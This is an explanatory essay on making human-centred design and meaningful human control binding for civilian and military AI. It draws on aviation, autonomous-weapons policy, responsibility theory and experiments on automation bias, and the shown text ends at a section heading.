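# Making human-centred design and meaningful human control binding requirements for AI, civilian and military

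## What human-centred design and meaningful human control mean, and what makes them binding

Human-centred design is a way of building systems around the people who will use them or live with their effects. Designers repeatedly study what those people do, build something, test it with them and revise it. People have meaningful human control over a system in use when they understand it well enough, and have the time, means and authority, to shape what it does and answer for the result. Human-centred design developed in ergonomics and aviation safety. Meaningful human control began as a demand in a campaign against autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments, armed forces and companies now appeal to both ideas when they promise that people will stay in control of artificial intelligence. These promises are not binding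 until someone has settled who must do what, and what happens if they don't.

If a law requires a human to be in control of lending decisions, a bank could comply with its literal wording by having a loan officer open each file its software recommends refusing, read the recommendation and click to confirm. For the law to help applicants, the officer also needs to see why the software scored the applicant low, have enough time to compare that with the file, and be allowed to disagree without having to persuade a manager each time. Someone also has to check whether this happens in practice. The rate at which the officer agrees with the software isn't enough to tell, because an officer who agrees on every file may be rubber-stamping, or the software may be right every time.

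The same rule could apply to an air-defence operator whose system tracks an incoming object, classifies it as a missile and will fire unless the operator vetoes the launch. According to Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, operators of air-defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to decide. That is too little time to investigate a radar track. People exercise most of what control they have over the launch beforehand, when they decide where the system can run in automatic mode, which speeds and angles of approach count as a threat, and what the operator will know about civilian flights nearby. A rule about the veto alone would not cover those decisions. Bode's analysis draws on the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and on two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and counts difficulties between operators and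 machines among the contributing factors.

### Human-centred design, from the cockpit to a standard

Aviation faced the problem early. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, wrote guidelines for NASA in response to a mixed safety record. US accident rates had held steady or fallen during the ten years in which highly automated two-pilot aircraft came into service, and automatic ground-proximity warnings had sharply cut one kind of crash. But another kind had appeared, in which the automation, or the crew's interaction with it, played a part. In crashes at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently had not checked that their aircraft were correctly set for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Billings suspected that long experience of dependable warnings had led crews to treat them as the first check rather than a backup.

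Billings defined human-centred automation as automation that cooperates with its operators towards goals they have stated. His principles start from the pilot's final responsibility for safety, which means the pilot must be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved in the operation, and staying involved requires information about it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because it sometimes fails. That is possible only if the automation normally behaves predictably, since otherwise the pilot can't tell a fault from its usual odd behaviour. Billings added that the automation should monitor the pilot too, and that each needs to know what the other intends. His concept excluded fully autonomous systems by definition, since the human has no critical role in them once the design is finished.

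Billings offered this framework as guidance for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots to debate. A later NASA review lists similar guidelines from 1985 onward. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* used the same framework as a model for power plants.

Part 210 of the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), usually cited as ISO 9241-210, gives a more general definition for computer products. It defines human-centred design as an approach that makes interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge of ergonomics. Design teams study the context of use, specify requirements, produce a design, evaluate it and repeat the process. The principles have changed little since an earlier standard, ISO 13407, and ISO reviewed and confirmed the current text in 2025.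 ISO prefers "human" to "user" because the process should also consider people who have a stake in a system without operating it, such as the applicant at the bank.

The standard is a weaker tool for control than its name suggests. ISO measures usability by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and does not cover health or safety in detail. A screen that lets a loan officer clear two hundred refusals a day without irritation could score very well on efficiency and satisfaction. Its effectiveness score would depend on whether anyone had listed catching the software's mistakes among the officer's goals. Conformance is also voluntary. ISO supplies a checklist that companies can use to support a claim of conformance, but the document does not oblige them to make one.

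### Meaningful human control, from weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes out of an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as only a small technical step, and potentially a lawful one. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British weapons policy campaign group Article 36, compared the two statements. The group wanted international law to contain a positive obligation to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control. It argued that a promise of "human control" alone would exclude almost nothing, because a human sets some of the mission's parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon.

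Its first sketch of what the phrase required had three parts. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested an object as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

Three years later Article 36 (2016) reduced the reasoning to two premises. People broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without any grasp of the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. Some control is therefore necessary, and the word "meaningful" marks the threshold it has to pass. Critics called the word vague. Richard Moyes, who prepared the comments behind the paper, replied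 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as empty until states had worked out the elements underneath. He proposed four: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and a framework of accountability. This is a fair defence of a negotiating phrase, but it does not help a court or a weapons tester much because, as Moyes acknowledged, it leaves open how much of each element is enough.

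The original wording also included "over individual attacks", which is often dropped. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to judge whether each attack is lawful, and Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the definition of an attack until a single approval covered a wide area and many hours. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that the phrase was being used without this qualifier, so it could mean control over the weapon, over the weapon's critical functions or over each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) defined it as control over the critical functions, selecting and engaging targets. A drafter has to choose one of these meanings, because a commander could have excellent control over when to launch a weapon and almost none over what it hits.

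Sources differ on the origin of meaningful human control. The Australian Army Research Centre credits Article 36 with the first use of the term and records that the idea became a major theme when 87 countries met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) does not attribute the concept to a single originator. Both accounts can be right if Article 36 coined the term for a concern that many people already had.

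Some military researchers dislike the term "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that control and autonomy conflict, since it is odd to acquire autonomous machines and then control them closely, and human commanders do not treat trusted subordinates that way either. It prefers the term "meaningful human command". In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen had already suggested a way to resolve the conflict, in which people decide beforehand what a system is for and within what limits it may act, and the machine has freedom only inside those limits. This removes the contradiction, but human control then depends almost entirely on the limits people set before launch and on the testing that shows the machine will respect them.

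The concept has since spread to civilian fields, including automated driving. Work there relies on a "tracking" condition, which *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) explains as a requirement that the vehicle respond to the reasons behind people's decisions. A driver with no hands on the wheel could then keep some control if the car gives way and overtakes for reasons the driver would recognise. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a simulator study in which participants overtook on a two-way road in a car with fully automated speed and partly automated steering. Because the field lacked methods for directly testing whether such an arrangement gives drivers control, the study combined data on what drivers did with questionnaires and interviews about their experience. Using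 both is sensible because drivers can be mistaken about how much control they have.

### How the two ideas fit together

Human-centred design is something developers do, while meaningful human control is something people have or lack when they use a particular system at a given time and place. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) holds that control is meaningful only when people have enough mental capacity to exercise it and the system behaves predictably enough in its surroundings. Design affects both conditions but cannot guarantee either. The paper's example is the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that a trained pilot and sensor operator fly from the same room with high-resolution video and a secure link. A crew with less training, or with three more aircraft to watch,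 would have less control from the same console.

Meaningful human control depends more strictly on design than the reverse. If the bank's software shows a score without reasons, the officer cannot judge whether the score is wrong, even with formal authority to overrule it. If the software shows the reasons well but the bank then doubles the daily quota, the officer loses control again, although the design hasn't changed. A rule that requires only a human-centred design process therefore doesn't cover how the system is used, while a rule that requires only control in use may apply too late, after the developer has already made control impossible.

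Van Diggelen and colleagues found that it is still unclear how to turn meaningful human control into design requirements that someone can implement and verify.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most rules and most sales literature describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop has no part once the system has started. The loan officer is in the loop and the air-defence operator is on it. The user of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies a search pattern until it detects a radar of the right type and then dives into it, is out of the loop.

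The labels "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position but not what the person can do there. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, gives the example of someone "in" the loop who presses a button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. By contrast, Van Diggelen and colleagues count the Harpy, an "out of the loop" weapon, as a case of meaningful control because its user gives detailed instructions beforehand, has to foresee conditions for two hours at most, and does not send it into places as unpredictable as a city. Article 36's position is stricter, since for any given environment it treats a larger area and a longer time as less control. The disagreement is about area, time and surroundings, which the label "out of the loop" does not describe.

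People also mean different things by "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to three traditions: in aviation it means a user who must prevent harm, in weapons policy a person who authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning someone whose corrections and labels help train the model. A company could truthfully advertise a human in the loop in the machine-learning sense to a customer who is hoping for someone to authorise consequential acts.

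A more basic disagreement is whether approving every case counts as oversight at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks in-the-loop approval as the strongest form of control, but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reject the ranking. They argue that someone whose approval the process needs to produce any output is a component of that process, whereas an overseer stands outside it and can correct it. By that reasoning the loan officer is not an overseer, and the bank needs someone who is in a position to notice a pattern of bad refusals and has the authority to halt the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar arrangement by different reasoning, with different human roles layered according to the stakes.

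This dispute matters more as AI systems act in longer sequences. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps. It proposes measuring whether people detect errors, how well and how fast they intervene, what mental load they carry and whether the system recovers. A drafter could turn any of these measures into a requirement. With a requirement for "a human in the loop", an inspector could check only that a human was there. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that indiscriminate use of the "in the loop" metaphor lets writers put systems in the best possible light, much as greenwashing does for pollution.

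### The five parts of a binding requirement

Five conditions turn a principle into an obligation. A specific party must owe the duty. The duty must require something that a person could fail to do. A test must distinguish meeting the duty from failing it. The duty-holder must keep evidence so that others can apply the test afterwards. A breach must have consequences for the duty-holder. The table shows all five for the two opening cases, using terms invented for illustration.

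| Part | Loan refusals | Air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Named duty-holder | The bank | The commander who authorises automatic mode |
| Stated duty | Officers see the main reasons for each score and can overturn it on their own authority | Automatic mode runs only within fixed limits of area, time and target type |
| Test | Officers catch a fixed share of wrong refusals planted among real files | Crews in a simulator veto a fixed share of false tracks in the seconds available |
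| Evidence | A log of each recommendation, the time spent on it, the decision and the reason | A log of settings, tracks, warnings and vetoes |
| Consequence | A fine, or an order to stop using the software | Loss of clearance to use automatic mode, and discipline for the commander |

The British pledge of 2013 lacked most of the parts of a binding requirement. It made the government responsible for human control, but nobody had defined the term. Article 36, drawing on official documents and ministers' answers in Parliament, reports that the government did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons, kept its rules of engagement confidential, and would not commit to telling Parliament before it deployed an autonomous weapon. An outsider could not show that the government had broken the pledge, or do anything about it if it had.

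ISO's standard has the opposite gap. It contains detailed requirements and a checklist, and no one owes conformance until a law or a contract says so. In practice the parts often come from different places, with a statute naming the duty-holder and the penalty, for instance, and a standard supplying the test. Six routes are in use:

- **Statute:** a legislature imposes the duty and regulators or courts enforce it, as with the human oversight that the EU's AI Act demands.
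- **Standard:** experts agree on a detailed method, which binds only those whom a law or contract ties to it.
- **Certification:** an assessor checks the product against set requirements and can refuse the certificate.
- **Contract:** a buyer makes payment depend on a test that the system and its operators must pass.
- **Military directive:** a defence ministry orders its own forces, as when the US Department of Defense requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
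- **Treaty:** states bind one another, which is what the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to do for autonomous weapons in 2023.

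## Deciding what human control is for

Where a rule on human control should place a person depends on what the person is there to do. An overseer who watches for patterns may be enough if a bank only wants to catch its software's wrong refusals, but if the bank owes each applicant a hearing, someone has to consider each applicant's case. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that most policy proposals on AI-enabled weapons rely on "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment", although people can exercise control over AI in different ways. According to a summary of the argument by PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic works, policymakers have to decide why they want people involved, what kind of involvement they want, and what exactly the policy governs.

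The purpose of human control has to be decided first because different purposes lead to different requirements. A requirement meant to reduce errors can lapse once the machine is good enough, but one meant to protect dignity still applies.

### Reasons for requiring a person

The most common reason for human control is that a person might catch the machine's mistakes. People and machines tend to err differently. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software have made it label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, which few people would do. Software can also work as designed and still produce a result nobody would defend. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* gives the example of ride prices that shoot up because people are fleeing a terrorist attack. Catching mistakes is a reason to require that the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone.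 It doesn't settle where in the process the person should be, which is a matter for testing. If tests show that the person adds nothing, or does harm by overruling good decisions, this reason doesn't justify keeping a person involved.

Another reason for human control is that humanitarian law places duties on people. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and a missile can neither obey nor break those duties. The judgement can come before the weapon acts. A grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, so whoever throws it has to decide first whether grenades are acceptable in that building, as Wood (2026) points out in the journal Ethics and Information Technology. The law therefore supports requiring that the person making the judgement know what the weapon responds to and who is likely to be nearby, and that the judgement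 still hold when the weapon strikes. The philosopher Peter Asaro wants a human decision close in time to each attack for this reason.

Human control can also serve to keep someone accountable for harm. Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow, writing about weapons, described what philosophers now call the responsibility gap, in which a machine does serious harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus. The commander did not expect the mistake, the programmers never saw this battlefield, and the reviewers who approved the weapon could not test every case. A war-crimes conviction normally requires intent or knowledge, and they may all have lacked both.

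Susanne Burri, another philosopher, thinks a conscientious commander can close the gap by using such weapons only where the conditions for permissible killing clearly hold. A commander who uses them anywhere else is to blame. Under Johannes Himmelreich's definition of the control this requires, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if without that order it would not happen in any of them. But it is hard to know which situations are similar. A newer version of the Harpy, the radar-seeking munition, can search for up to nine hours, and in that time an enemy could park a radar beside a hospital. Making the state pay compensation regardless of fault would help the victims but punish no one. So the responsibility argument supports requiring a named person who understood the system, could have refused to use it, and knew in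 advance that they would answer for the result.

Arguments from dignity apply even when a machine is accurate. Asaro and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected to letting a machine take a life at all. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody has decided that its target should die. The World Council of Churches' *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026) bases the same objection on the God-given dignity of every human being. A milder civilian case is TU Delft's example of a job applicant whom a hiring algorithm has wrongly turned down and who wants a person to consider them properly. Dignity supports requiring a human decision about the particular individual, made before the harm by someone able to decide otherwise.

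Burri is unpersuaded by the dignity argument, and compares the weapon to a lion, whose hunting shows its prey no disrespect. The comparison seems weak because people send the weapon, whereas a lion hunts on its own. A harder problem for the argument is that armies already kill people no one has considered individually, for instance with artillery. Its defenders have to explain why a machine that picks its own target is worse than a shell that doesn't, and they will probably have to argue that it is worse because it sorts people into those it kills and those it spares.

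Control can also be about who has the right to decide. In an armed force this is command authority, and Wood quotes a 2025 UN draft that would require autonomous weapons to operate under a responsible chain of command. Among citizens it is democratic authority. A prisoner whose parole depends partly on a risk score may be entitled to understand and contest that score even if it is accurate and errs equally often across racial groups. Both kinds of authority support institutional rules on who may authorise, halt or challenge a system, and putting a person at the console would not satisfy those rules.

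Davidovic has elsewhere listed a less comfortable purpose for human control: reassurance. A backup driver might make pedestrians trust an automated car without making it any safer. Anyone drafting a rule for that purpose ought to say so, because a person with no real control over the system would satisfy the rule.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn these concerns into conditions engineers could design for. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if whatever produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may recognise a reason to help someone in the street but be unable to step outside. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's.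 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked how these two tests could be adapted to cases where a machine does part of the work.

Their tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators and interfaces, to respond to the human moral reasons and the facts relevant in the circumstances. It must do so in situations that might have arisen as well as in the one that did. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly but wasn't tracking wolves, because it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

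Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

Tracking requires a drone attacking a building to detect any children inside and break off if their presence removes the commander's justification. Suppose the drone's programmers know that it often misses children but regard its use as the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but, after too little training, believes the drone can recognise children. Tracing requires at least one person both to know the drone's limits and to accept responsibility for its use. Nobody here does both, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody intended any misuse.

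In the civilian example, an automated car should follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not its owner's private interpretation of them. If it cannot deal safely with cyclists, engineers can improve its perception or the city can give it a separate lane, because tracking depends on the surroundings as much as on the car. Tracing is about the people, so with assisted cruise control, someone has to find out whether drivers are able and willing to do the part left to them, and change the training or licensing if they aren't.

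Meeting both conditions does not make a use lawful. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town for military advantage can satisfy both, and is culpable because the attack was under control. The conditions also leave open whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough, so a legislature would have to settle both questions before an inspector could apply the conditions.

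Wood rejects tracking as a requirement for control. An office thermostat remains under its owner's control even though it cannot know that a sick visitor needs a warmer room, and a person who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls it, though in a criminally negligent way. For Wood, people control a machine when they understand it well enough to foresee and limit what it will do. The thermostat example is a weaker objection than it seems, because tracking applies to the owner and the thermostat together. But for a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, Wood's account is easier to turn into a rule, because an inspector can check the limits and the user's understanding of them beforehand.

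### Three roles and no single rule

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini derive what human control of weapons requires from three roles that a person must play in every attack. As "fail-safe actor", the person keeps a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive harm. As "accountability attractor", the person can be held criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law. As "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

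They reject a single rule for all weapons because each candidate fails for some of them. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. That may work for a known, fixed target, but much less well for a weapon that searches for targets for hours while civilians move around beneath it. Forbidding all autonomy would outlaw Iron Dome and similar defences against incoming rockets and shells, which few people object to. Requiring a supervisor with a veto suits those defences, but supervision of ever faster offensive weapons would be only nominal because their decisions would be too quick to follow.

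Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead set the level of control by what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They use a scale of five levels:

1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can veto.
5. A program acts alone once someone has activated it.

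By default, only levels 1 and 2 would be acceptable. States could agree exceptions, such as level 4 for purely defensive systems aimed at objects, or level 3 for targets that people chose during planning. A weapon that loiters, learns or swarms would normally need more human control. Level 5 would count as incompatible with meaningful control unless the area and time were so narrow that the user was in effect choosing the target.

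Britain has drawn such a line before. An early version of its Brimstone missile could only find targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. The scheme's weakness is political, since states that rely on autonomous weapons would have to accept a default they could relax only by agreement with others.

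### Objections and replies

If machines make fewer mistakes than people, insisting on human control may lead to more deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested early in the debate that weapons without fear or anger, with cautious rules for opening fire, might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not take success for granted. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine with a better average record can still make disastrous errors that a person would have caught. That is true, but human control helps only if the person does catch those errors without adding others. If the purpose of human control is to catch errors, Arkin's argument should win wherever the measurements support it. His argument does not refute the case for human control based on dignity or responsibility, but people who make that case should accept that requiring human control may sometimes lead to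 the death of someone the machine would have spared.

A second worry is that the overseer may be there mainly to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology at their own expense. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off pumps that were still helping. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

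Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot is left to blame when the interaction between the two fails.

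Elish writes mostly about public blame, not legal liability, and accepts that automation has made flying safer. The argument counts against naming a responsible person without giving them any power, not against human control as such. A rule meant to preserve responsibility should make the organisation prove that its overseer had the information, time and authority to act, and should hold responsible anyone who withheld these. This is achievable. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. By the time the press reported it, months of inquiry had put the fault with the manufacturer, not the technicians.

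An overseer can also have formal power and stop using it. Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets than about weapons that select them, because someone approving a machine's list can defer to it, whereas someone planning an autonomous attack has to think through the targets, the bystanders and the limits in advance. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on large language models, which armed forces now use for intelligence analysis and battle management, pose a risk to human judgement that may be impossible to mitigate. Elke Schwarz, writing on the ICRC (2018) blog, went further and doubted that control would be enough to secure moral responsibility, because digital systems shape how their users think about force.

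Critics still call "meaningful" vague, perhaps too vague to bind anyone. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word the Achilles' heel of the debate, and Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* asks where its threshold lies. Wood wants to keep the concept but objects that its best-known advocates rarely specify the control they want. Wood argues that a demand for direct human control over every individual attack is a "ban in disguise" that would also prohibit widely accepted missile defences. Some of these advocates openly call for a ban, but a state that had agreed to control would have reason to object if it found that it had agreed to a prohibition.

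Vague terms can be legally binding. Humanitarian law requires "feasible" precautions and negligence law requires "reasonable" care, and courts and practice have clarified over time what both words mean. No comparable body of decisions exists for "meaningful" or for the UN expert group's newer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Drafters therefore have to specify what these terms require, and stating the purpose of human control lets them determine which facts would count as a breach.

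Existing law may be enough. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that commanders who ignore the procedures are clearly culpable. Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, similarly argues that control over military planning, together with control over design, makes even "full" autonomy unproblematic. Wood's examples support this view. For instance, an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer may be acceptable at night, when farmers are at home, but not next to a building site.

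Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can have control from a distance and well before the strike, but they doubt that commanders can do what the procedures assume. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to consider before launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators are trained. Existing law puts the duty on the commander without guaranteeing that anyone can answer those questions. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith, but a binding rule has to work on people who are careless or in a hurry. The strongest case is therefore for a fairly narrow new law that would oblige states to give commanders the test results and training they need, and forbid use where these are missing.

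### What each purpose requires someone to show

| Purpose | What the duty-holder must show | If the machine becomes more accurate than people |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Measured detection: person and machine together do better than the machine alone | The human check can go if it no longer helps |
| Complying with law | The person whom the law addresses knew enough to judge the action, and the judgement still held when the machine acted | The duty remains, though it may be easier to meet |
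| Keeping someone responsible | A named person understood the system, could refuse to use it, and knew they would answer for it | The duty remains |
| Dignity | Someone considered the individual and could have decided otherwise | A human decision may still be necessary, even at the cost of more errors |
| Democratic or command authority | Identified people can authorise, halt or challenge the system, and their decisions take effect | The duty remains |

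## What people can do when asked to oversee an AI system

A rule that relies on a person to catch a machine's errors assumes that the person can tell when the machine is wrong. A rule that holds the person responsible assumes much the same, since it is unfair to blame someone for missing what nobody in that position would have noticed. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, checked whether lawmakers had evidence that people can do this.

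Green collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court cases, on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Only seven call for "meaningful" human input, and none of those defines the word precisely. Few of the documents cite research on how people use algorithms, and those that do mostly cite it to express doubts.

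Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who clicks "confirm", and the ban does not apply to courts or child-welfare offices, where a person already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials depart from the algorithm in the right cases. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green thinks requiring "meaningful" oversight adds little because much of that requirement is the power to override the algorithm, which those judges already had.

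Some evidence points the other way. Green mentions that staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green surveyed the policies systematically but drew on experiments more selectively, so the article can't show how large the problem is, and pooled results are a better guide.

### Whether the pair beats the machine alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Combining people and AI brought gains when people outperformed the AI and losses when the AI outperformed people.

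If the bank's software judges loan applications better than its officers do, then on these figures, officers who use the software will probably do better than officers who don't, but worse than the software alone.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Again, people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The best reason to take this pattern seriously is that it held for two generations of technology.

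There are several reasons to be careful with the numbers. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Results differ so much between studies that the average is a weak guide to any particular bank or radar. Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage of the automated process. The experiments mostly test people who do a task with an AI's help. They do not test the role Baum and Laux would give a person, which is to stand outside the process and watch for patterns.

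*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with physicians that support the same conclusion. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In another, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis, but physicians who had it again showed no advantage over the AI.

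A company can truthfully report that its staff do better with the software than without it, but that doesn't show a regulator whether they do better than the software would alone. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, so the number of tasks where adding a person lowers average performance will probably grow. That weakens the case for a human check whose only purpose is to reduce errors.

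### How people come to miss a machine's errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 programmers oversee an AI coding agent. This is probably the study closest to how many people now work with AI. Each programmer had six short tasks in which the agent wrote a Python function, such as one that totals a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the remaining two, it contained an error that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functionality.

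Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the work. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught the error, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably reading or thinking, so a log that counts keystrokes could rank a careless overseer above a careful one.

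Errors are hard to catch partly because vigilance fades quickly. Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable. Users describe the same thing in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), an interview study. One software practitioner worried about an agent's permission requests at first, then paid less attention as they became familiar. Another thought that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one.

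People also anchor on an answer once they have seen it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their other three recommendations were sound, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably larger than the average suggests.

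That trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong recommendations in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals lowered their accuracy significantly below what they managed unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

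People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) of a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. The review, which covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military, explained automation bias by where people direct their limited attention. An officer with two hundred files to clear will look hardest at whatever the software has not already decided.

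Finally, people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate can therefore make its overseer worse at catching its errors, though total harm may still fall because there are fewer errors to miss.

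In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with an AI whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Readers became less accurate with the AI in 32 observations (0.6%), and the researchers attributed only 12 of those to a reader adopting the AI's error. These readers were practising their own profession with the evidence in front of them. The programmers probably had a harder check to make, because they could find a hidden error only by reading the code closely, reasoning through the requirements or devising their own tests.

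### Overruling good advice, and whose preferences win

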